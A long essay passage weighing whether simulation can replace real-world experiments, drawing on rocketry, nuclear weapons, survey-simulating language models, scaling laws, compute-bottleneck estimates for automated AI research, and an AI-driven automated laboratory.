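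The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4, and shut down when a value that depended on the rocket's speed unexpectedly grew larger than it ever had on Ariane 4. The official inquiry found that, in their full simulations of the flight, engineers had replaced the real guidance unit with a program that imitated its output. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure in a simulation that ran the real software with data from the flight.

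Ariane 5 therefore shows that Lee's argument is too strong. A simulation can reveal a failure that nobody has imagined if the failure follows from parts the simulator already represents correctly. His argument works better when the simulator lacks a physical effect, because more computing cannot produce an effect that the equations leave out.

Real tests can have the same weakness if they don't reproduce the conditions of use. Falcon 1's third flight failed in August 2008 because the first stage's engine kept pushing slightly after shutdown, and the first stage ran into the second after they separated. SpaceX had tested the engine on the ground, but the pressure left in it after shutdown was lower than that of the surrounding air, so the push was hardly noticeable. In space, that pressure was enough to move the stage. SpaceX lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and the fourth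 flight reached orbit the next month.

### Nuclear weapons and airliners

Nuclear weapons are probably the best evidence that simulation can replace real tests. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, then kept its weapons in service for more than three decades without exploding any. Scientists simulate how the weapons would perform, now using El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that can perform about 1.8 × 10^18 operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Each year, the heads of the three weapons laboratories must report whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and whether a test explosion is needed.

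Simulations of nuclear weapons depend heavily on measurement. Scientists adjust and check them against records of past nuclear tests. They also take some warheads apart every year to look for signs of ageing, X-ray mock weapons as ordinary explosives crush them, and do underground experiments with amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. The National Ignition Facility, a building-sized laser, briefly produces temperatures and pressures like those in an exploding weapon. This work costs billions of dollars a year.

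The question is also narrow, because the scientists mostly need to know whether an old design that once worked still works after decades in storage. A new design is riskier to judge by calculation, as the Castle Bravo test showed in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb, would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra fuel. A simulator built on the same assumption would also have underestimated the explosion, however powerful the computer.

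Simulation has greatly reduced the physical testing of new aircraft designs. Boeing says it tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. This was possible partly because engineers could check their programs against decades of wind tunnel and flight measurements. Boeing still flew six test aircraft for thousands of hours before the 787 carried passengers.

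The airflow simulations were accurate, and the wing worked well. But the batteries, which those simulations didn't cover, caught fire. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries failed within days of each other in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and regulators grounded the aircraft for about three months.

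An AI that designs aircraft could probably reduce the number of physical tests further. It could use the measurements that make today's programs reliable, and try far more wing designs than any human team. But it would have no such measurements for a machine based on unfamiliar materials or physics, where a very capable AI might otherwise have its greatest advantage.

### Can language models stand in for people?

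Many tests depend on how people react, and Lee thought that simulating people meant simulating their brains. But language models may be able to predict what people would say without reproducing how they think, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They also need much less computing than a brain simulation. The model with 100 billion parameters described earlier takes 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of one brain-equivalent at the middle estimate. Simulating 1,000 customers in a shop this way would therefore take as much computing as 20 brain-equivalents.

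In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict how 1,052 Americans would answer survey questions. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, and the model then used the transcript to answer as that person would. Its answers matched the person's 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time, so the model matched their answers about 85% as often as they did themselves. When the model was given only a person's age, sex, race and political views, this ratio was about 71%.

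Language models can also predict the average results of some experiments. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 US survey experiments, with 476 measured effects and more than 105,000 participants, and asked GPT-4 to predict the effects. The correlation between its predictions and the real results was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4 did as well on studies that were unpublished when its training ended, so it was not simply reproducing results from its training data. It tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

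The results are much worse for individual people and for the relations between their answers. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies on a panel of Americans and on their "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

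James Bisbee and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in 2024, when they had ChatGPT imitate participants in a large American election survey. The average answers were close to the real ones, but 48% of the estimated relationships between characteristics differed significantly from those for real people, and about a third of these pointed in the opposite direction. The model also gave different answers to the same questions a few months later. It was much weaker than today's models, but a newer model still has to be checked against people to know whether it is better.

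More data about behaviour does help to predict it. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models did in nearly all the experiments. Like AlphaFold's data on proteins, Centaur's training data came from the real world.

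Responses in surveys and laboratory games are also easier to predict than the behavior of customers or voters, who influence one another and respond to events that nobody has written about yet. Simulated customers are therefore more useful for a first selection than for a final test. If simulated customers rank 1,000 advertisements roughly correctly, a company can test only the top 20 on real people.

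## Does an AI that does AI research need to simulate the outside world?

Someone who designs a bridge has to build or simulate it to find out whether it stands, but an AI that designs another AI can train the new version and measure its performance, because the product is a program. This is a serious problem for the sceptic's argument, because the fourth premise, about the computing needed to simulate a world, doesn't apply.

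AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, already does this on a small scale. It rewrites code and scores each version with automatic tests, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* mentions that AlphaEvolve's improvements cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. It did so mainly by making one heavily used routine 23% faster.

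A computer can time a routine in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method produces a better model takes much longer because it requires training a model. A full-sized run can occupy most of a company's chips for months, so researchers test nearly all their ideas on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones.

### Small runs that predict large ones

This hope rests on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it. A simple one is

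L = E + k/C^a

where L is the loss, or average error in predicting the next token, C is the training compute in FLOP, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Researchers find E, k and a by fitting the formula to small runs. For language models, a is about 0.15, so ten times as much computing removes about 29% of the loss above E.

Suppose a laboratory trains three models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and fits the curve to their losses. It can then predict the loss of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the three trials together use about a nine-thousandth of that model's computing. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing.

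Scaling laws can also show developers what to change. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, which outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, with about the same training compute.

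A scaling law can fit small runs very well and still be a poor guide to large ones. The mistake that Chinchilla corrected, for example, came from a scaling law that OpenAI researchers had fitted to smaller runs in 2020. Based on it, they recommended spending most of any extra computing on larger models. Later studies traced much of the error to how the researchers had tuned the small runs and counted the models' parameters.

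Small runs can also rank two methods wrongly. For example, a new method's loss above E might be 5% higher than the old method's at 10^22 FLOP but fall slightly faster as computing grows, with a = 0.16 instead of 0.15. At 10^26 FLOP, the new method's loss above E would be about 4% lower, and the old method would need about a third more computing to match it. A laboratory that compared them only at the smaller size would reject the method that works better at the larger one.

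There is some evidence that looking only at small models would miss most of the progress in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for the first stage of training 1.5-fold per year for small models but 2.5-fold per year for the largest. Over five years, that would be about eightfold for small models and nearly a hundredfold for the largest.

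Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. OpenAI could predict how often GPT-4 would solve some programming problems, but said that other abilities remained hard to predict. Post-training adds to the difficulty because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, laboratories have published little about how reinforcement learning scales. A small run is therefore a kind of simulator for a large one, with its own sim-to-real gap. But developers can check a small run's predictions by training a slightly larger model, and there is no similar way to check a simulation of a war.

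### What experiments cost

An AI that does AI research saves computing by not simulating the outside world, but it uses that computing for experiments instead. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only about 10% went into final training runs. The proportions seem to be similar at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models.

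*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. This figure probably differs so much from the 90% because the two count different things. The 90% includes all training that did not directly produce a released model, and some of the spending reported as training may also have been experimental.

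Millions of automated researchers would add little to progress if there were only enough chips to test a few of their ideas. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first gives the sceptic's case, which is that machine learning is empirical, so researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. Better planning can make the experiments more productive, but only up to a point. As researchers use up the easy ideas, each new one takes more experiments to find, so progress slows unless the supply of computing grows.

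Economists have a formula for this kind of bottleneck:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured as a multiple of today's level. The weight α sets how much each input matters, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and with today's experiment compute (K = 1) the pace cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). The table uses Davidson's assumption that α is 0.5.

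| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI had suggested a value of about −0.4 for ρ, based on a study of American factories. If that were right for AI research, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make progress at most six times as fast. Davidson finds this limit implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The factory estimates come from places where the ratio of workers to machines varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding more workers rather than cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every colleague were as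 good as the best one.

Davidson points out that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and these don't need any less computing if the largest models keep growing. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen. Yet progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, though the number of researchers also grew rapidly in that time, which may have hidden a weaker one.

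He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, even with bottlenecks, though he says more research could change his mind. He defines a software explosion as better software multiplying effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year, without new hardware.

### Why two estimates disagree

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the bottleneck directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the companies divided their money between staff and research computing as prices changed. Their equation is

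ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is another way to write Davidson's ρ, since σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace computing. If it is below 1, a shortage of computing holds back progress however much labour there is.

In their basic version, Whitfill and Wu find that σ is about 2.6. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. With σ at 2.6, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee when its relative price halves. This estimate supports the view that an intelligence explosion will happen.

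Their other version measures experiments by how many nearly full-sized training runs a company can afford. These runs became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The companies spent a growing share of their money on them anyway, which suggests that they had no good substitute for these runs. This version gives a σ of −0.1, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

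The same spending can therefore support an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion, depending on whether the useful unit of computing is a FLOP or a nearly full-sized run. That depends on how well small runs predict large ones. The optimistic conclusion is closer to the truth if a researcher can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size of the largest, but not if important changes must be tried at nearly full size.

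The data are too weak to settle the question. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. They warn that this assumption could make the pessimistic estimate badly wrong, because it keeps the number of nearly full-sized experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

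### How much has AI sped up AI research?

There is also direct evidence from inside a laboratory. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers were still in control and mostly used the AI as an assistant.

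METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models.

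The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where automated research should help most. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead, but the redactions cover its analysis of the bottlenecks.

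Anthropic is more cautious. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, the company said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but did not claim that it already had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's results show that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

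Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If all research labour had grown twelvefold, Davidson's formula would give a pace of about 3 with ρ at −0.2, or 1.8 with ρ at −1. The measured pace of 1.9 doesn't establish that the bottleneck is severe, because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about the newest model, while the 1.9 is an average over the past year. People are also poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

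### Feedback and the length of a cycle

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the acceleration would sustain itself with no additional staff or chips. Their condition is

a × b × c > 1

where a is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, b is how much a more capable AI adds to that effort, and c is how much better algorithms add to the AI's capability. They set a at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and get 6.5 for c. So b has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

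They estimate from engineers' reports that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. They made this rough calculation in September 2026, before METR's report, and they think the 9% has been rising. The estimate is better evidence that the loop had not yet sustained itself than that it won't in the future.

A loop that passes 1 may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing falls by only about half, and further progress on the same process would barely reduce it further. Some improvements also have low ceilings. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts as a result, because AI will help most with the parts of the work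 that are easy to check.

The length of each cycle also matters. If every round of improvement adds 10%, a three-month cycle gives 46% growth per year, while a one-week cycle gives about 140-fold growth. Ord points out that cycles in AI research differ enormously in length. An AI can take seconds to rewrite the software that organises its work, a better method for the first stage of training takes months to produce gains, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The fast cycles improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of gains unless the slow ones keep up.

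Ord expects each kind of cycle to have a minimum length. If so, and if each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth would speed up while AI was shortening the cycles, then become a very fast exponential until it reached other limits. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between an improvement and the extra research it makes possible, and allows for part of the gain to be lost in between.

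Small trial runs can shorten the wait. A trial that uses a thousandth of the computing of a 100-day run would take 2.4 hours on the same chips if it could keep them all busy. But small models can't use that many chips efficiently, so laboratories run many trials side by side. This saves time when the experiments are independent, but not when each one depends on the result of the last.

### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

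All of this concerns how quickly AI research can improve an AI's results on tests that a data centre can run. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate this research but doubts that a broadly capable superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable when people make it their target. Reed thinks an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, because the improvement would not carry over to the outside world.

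Reed starts from the claim that people and AIs alike need practice to get good at most things. An AI can do well on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses, so intelligence is not a single quantity. Companies now improve their models largely by building practice environments, and one supplier, Mechanize, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single observed failure. He sees no reason why this piecemeal work should become unnecessary once AI does the research.

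For most jobs, the material to practise on does not exist. Programming is unusual because the internet is full of programs, and writing programs is the job. For other work, it mostly has advice and commentary. Reed compares training on this text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model can write well about strategy for the board game Dominion and still play it badly, and learning to predict every word of a president's biography would not teach it to win an election.

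People often reply that future models will learn from much less data. Reed's main answer is that even a more efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. For example, no AI company has records showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's army most, because nobody has built and flown them all. Reed also doubts that models will come to need much less data, because he thinks much of the past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms.

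He gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. One is that automated researchers could not tell whether they were improving. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that SWE-bench's automatic graders accept. It would be much harder to judge an AI's progress at running for president from a test that other AIs had written.

The other reason, which Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want and how much they will pay become known only when millions of them choose among real products. According to Reed, this information does not exist until people act, so neither a better data collector nor an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could obtain it beforehand. He compares a self-improved AI leaving its data centre to himself playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where the strategies he spends weeks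 preparing become useless within minutes of meeting the other players.

Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put their systems to work throughout the economy, or recreate parts of it, to get the feedback they need. He thinks this makes superintelligence slower to arrive and more visible, but not impossible. He also admits that parts of the argument are guesswork, and that some marketing, communications and legal work may be exceptions, as programming is.

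Reed's claim about markets seems too strong. People's past choices predict many of their future ones, so a supermarket can forecast next week's milk sales. His claim is more plausible for new products, new strategies and anything that depends on how rivals respond, because past choices are a weaker guide there. These are also the cases where a superintelligence should have most to contribute.

### Does skill at code and mathematics carry over?

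Reed's argument would fail if an AI that trained only on checkable tasks became good at everything else too. There is some evidence of this. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere, an AI company, found that including code in a model's early training improved its reasoning about ordinary text by up to 8.2% and its general knowledge by up to 4.2%, compared with training on text alone. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gain in programming, which improved about twelvefold.

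The results for later stages of training are mixed. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not show similar gains in other fields. They then trained the same model on mathematics in two ways. The improvement carried over fairly well when the model learned by reinforcement learning, but the model often got worse at other things when it learned by imitating worked solutions.

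In another 2025 study, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in six fields. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised in a different field, but they mostly needed direct practice to improve at logic puzzles, tables and predicting the behaviour of programs. The researchers attribute this difference to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in the models' early training. This fits Reed's view, since practice in another field seems to bring out knowledge a model already has more than it adds new knowledge.

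None of these studies tests the kind of work Reed has in mind. They all measure success on questions with known answers, and nobody has a benchmark that shows whether an AI can run a hospital. In an economic model, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise accepts that the resulting systems could be superhuman in some sciences but not at handling physical objects.

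### Could a fast learner catch up after deployment?

An AI doesn't have to master every job inside the data centre if it can learn new ones quickly after it is deployed. A doctor who moves to a new country, for example, has to learn about its hospitals but doesn't have to study medicine again. Automated researchers could therefore concentrate on making an AI that learns better, and let it learn specific jobs by doing them.

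Reed replies that they could not tell which learning method was best without trying each one on a varied set of real problems. This is probably the weakest part of his argument. Researchers can test how fast an AI learns with games it has never played, unfamiliar programming languages and new branches of mathematics, where a computer can check the results. They can also give it historical records up to a certain date and see how well it predicts what happened next. In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent on a vast range of computer-generated tasks in a simulated 3D world, and it then learned new tasks there about as quickly as people did.

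But those new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones. An AI that learns new games quickly may still be slow to learn a job where the goal is vague, the results arrive late and other people change their behaviour in response. Historical records have a related weakness, because they show how people responded to what somebody did, not how they would have responded to what the AI would have done. So training inside the data centre can probably produce a faster learner, but only tests in the outside world can show which other tasks it learns quickly.

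The learner would still need feedback from each new job, though it might get this quickly. If a million copies each served ten customers a day and shared what they learned, they would see 10 million results daily. Detecting a two-point gain in a success rate takes about 20,000 results, which the copies would collect in roughly three minutes. A company could learn to handle complaints or write advertisements very quickly this way. But if the copies were approving five-year loans, they would still have to wait years to find out how many borrowers repaid them.

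## When are real tests better than simulated ones?

In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 piece in The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, based a general argument on delays like the wait for loan repayments. He disagreed with the many people who expected an AI smarter than humans to solve most scientific problems within days. He imagined such an AI appearing in 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

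### Cells and colliders set the pace

Kelly thought that these people confused intelligence with work. In his view, nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the research and thinking about it, because the research doesn't contain the necessary data. New data come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A cleverer scientist cannot make a cell's metabolism run faster. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles unless somebody built a collider.

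Simulation only partly avoids the delay. Scientists can run a simulated cell much faster than a real one, but Kelly pointed out that they have to check it against real cells, which live at their usual speed. A computer might take an hour to predict what a new drug does to patients over ten years, but a full check of that prediction takes ten years. Old medical records on similar drugs can shorten the wait. A reader of Kelly's *Thinkism* on Substack objected that scientists already experiment on "digital twins" of real systems, and that such experiments are a form of thinking. This objection is a good one when someone has already checked the twin against the real system.

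*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experiments: run them faster, make them smaller, run many at once and choose better ones. It describes a laboratory machine that ran 1,536 chemical tests at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound. It also suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond the size of a cell, dropped in a tiny vacuum chamber. A fall from the tower takes over three seconds, while a fall of one millimetre takes about 14 thousandths of a second. The smaller test works because gravity acts on the grain as it does on the weights. But ten cells in a dish don't age faster than a whole person, and they can't show what a drug does to the liver.

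*Think Twice* is more convincing about discoveries that were delayed because nobody had the idea. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew one until 1783. The reply also concedes Kelly's main point, since it accepts that physical experiments will still be needed to verify models.

How much faster thinking helps depends on how much of a project consists of waiting. If waiting for experiments takes up a share w of the time, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

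1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. With thinking 1,000 times as fast, a project that was 10% waiting speeds up about tenfold, one that was half waiting speeds up twofold, and one that was 90% waiting speeds up by only 11%. Kelly's examples have a large w, and the balloon had a small one.

### Can thought replace trial and error?

In an online debate in 2012, a biologist who worked on the molecular motors inside cells argued that even if a self-improving AI could analyse existing data millions of times better than people and propose excellent experiments, somebody would still have to carry them out. The biologist therefore expected an AI designing better hardware for itself to make one modest improvement and then have to wait for new measurements. A critic replied that nobody had shown the existing data to be insufficient, and asked whether an AI with the nuclear physics of 1950 could have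 designed a hydrogen bomb without further tests. But the critic also put the chance that an AI could design tiny robots from existing data alone at less than 10%.

Sokolsky's *Contra EY*, a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, tries to estimate the delay. It points out that even very fast projects relied on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, but mass-produced aeroplanes took 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts. Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus, but mRNA vaccines took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis. Sokolsky concluded that an AI, however clever, would need about 30 years of trial and error to develop a really new technology.

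These periods are a poor measure of how long the tests took. Commenters noted that submarines, another of Sokolsky's examples, went undeveloped for decades because few people were working on them, and that other inventions had to wait for better materials. One commenter agreed that an AI would need plenty of trial and error but saw no reason why it should be as slow as people. The Wright brothers' work supports this. In late 1901 they took only a couple of months to test about 200 small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel.

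Ruthenis argued in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* that practice is useful only because it reveals how a situation works. Someone who learns the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a single game. An AI that already understood how a situation works could calculate what to do and would learn nothing more from practice.

The obvious difficulty is getting that understanding. A critic gave the example of an unfamiliar pinball table, whose worn bumpers and slight bumps nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. A person might need thousands of games to master it. An AI could instead roll the ball across every part of the table, film it and calculate the rest. It would need far fewer trials, but it would still need some. Ruthenis answered that such measurements are not practice, and accepted that a rocket designer with no prototypes would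 still need small-scale experiments.

By this stage they disagreed mostly about the word "practice", because filming a real table is a real test whatever it is called. They still disagreed about how often existing data are enough. Ruthenis cited AlphaFold, which found patterns in protein data that people had missed. But AlphaFold learned from decades of measurements, and new technologies seldom have comparable data.

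### Price, delay and error

If some contact with reality is necessary, an AI still has to decide which tests to run there. A test has three costs. Its price is the money, materials and computing it uses, plus any harm it does. Its delay is the time until the result arrives. Its error is the chance that the result leads to the wrong decision. A simple rule is to choose the test with the lowest total cost:

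total cost = P + vT + qL

Here P is the price, T is the delay in days, v is the cost of each day's delay, q is the chance of a wrong decision, and L is the cost of a wrong decision. For example, a company that loses $1,000 for each day it waits might have to choose between these two tests.

| | Simulated test | Real test |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Delay | 1 day | 30 days |
| Chance of a wrong decision | 20% | 5% |
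| Total if a mistake costs $100,000 | $22,000 | $85,000 |
| Total if a mistake costs $10 million | about $2 million | $580,000 |

The two totals are equal when a mistake costs $520,000. The company should simulate if a mistake would cost less than that and run the real test if it would cost more. The same simulator can therefore be good enough for choosing a packaging design but not for choosing a medicine.

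For an AI that improves itself, v may be very high because each day of waiting postpones every later improvement, which favours simulation. But L may be high too, because the AI's successors can inherit a mistake, and a high L favours real tests.

The simulator's q is the hardest number to obtain, because researchers can find it only by comparing the simulator with real results. Suppose they test 100 designs both ways and the simulator is wrong about 20 of them. Its true error rate is then probably between 12% and 28%. The real tests take only 30 days if all 100 run at the same time. But the estimated error rate applies only to similar designs, so researchers need new real tests when an AI proposes something very different.

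### Twenty rounds of thirty days

The rule covers a single decision, but research often takes many rounds, each planned from the results of the last. The time taken by steps that must happen one after another is called serial time. If each round takes 30 days and a project needs 20 rounds, the project takes 600 days. Running a thousand copies of the experiment in each round makes the results more reliable but doesn't shorten the project.

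Only shorter or fewer rounds would shorten the project. With 20 rounds of 10 days each, it takes 200 days, and with 10 such rounds it takes 100.

Running more experiments at once can sometimes reduce the number of rounds. For example, suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest effective dose of a compound among about a million possible doses. Testing the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so the chemist needs 20 rounds of one test each. Running 1,023 tests at once divides the range into 1,024 parts, so two rounds are enough. If each round takes 30 days, this shortens the search from 600 days to 60, but increases the number of tests from 20 to 2,046.

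This works because the chemist can list all the doses in advance. It fails when each round produces something that the next one needs, such as a new generation of mice. Chips are an important case for self-improvement. A commenter quoted by Sokolsky says that a new chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go through a factory. Even if an AI designed each chip instantly, it could make and test only two or three successive designs a year. The commenter expected a superintelligence to shorten that time, but only after designing and building faster machines.

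### Ten thousand candidates

A simulator that is too inaccurate to identify the best candidate may still be useful for discarding bad ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work. A laboratory test costs $100 and a rough simulation costs $1. The company simulates all the candidates and discards the 90% that look worst, which leaves 1,000 to test in the laboratory. If those 1,000 include 80 of the 100 working drugs, the results are as follows.

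| | Test everything | Simulate first |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Total price | $1,000,000 | $110,000 |
| Good candidates found | 100 | 80 |
| Price per good candidate | $10,000 | $1,375 |

Simulating first also saves time if the laboratory is small. If it can run 1,000 tests at once and each test takes 30 days, testing every candidate takes 300 days, while testing only those left after simulation takes 30.

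In exchange, the company loses 20 good candidates, which hardly matters if it needs only one drug that works. The loss matters more if the company wants the best drug, because the best candidate may be unusual and simulators tend to be least reliable about unusual things. The company would also find the loss hard to notice, because the 20 good candidates are spread among 9,000 discarded ones and it would have to test about 450 of those to expect to find one.

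A simulator no better than chance would keep only 10 good candidates, at $11,000 each, slightly more than they would cost without simulation. But the simulator only has to be a little better than chance to be worthwhile. In this example, it pays for itself if it keeps more than 11 of the 100 good candidates.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

Robots can make real tests cheaper and shorten the time between rounds. The largest recent example comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply with cell-free synthesis, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and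 GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 trays of mixtures that GPT-5 designed had serious mistakes. In one of them, an error in converting units left nothing in the mixtures but two kinds of sugar.

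Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they also improved the DNA and the cell extract. In that round, GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper with the best published recipe. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much of the gain was due to GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that people were needed to improve the procedures and handle the chemicals, and that the result still has to be shown for other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, it produced six of them in amounts large enough to see in a standard test.

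The slowness of cells, which Kelly pointed to, explains little of how long the project took. The mixtures usually needed 20 hours to react, so six rounds would have taken five days if all the mixtures in each round had reacted side by side. The other 25 weeks or so went on things such as preparation, queues for the machines and changes to the method. Better automation could therefore make this kind of research much faster, although it would save less time in research on living animals.

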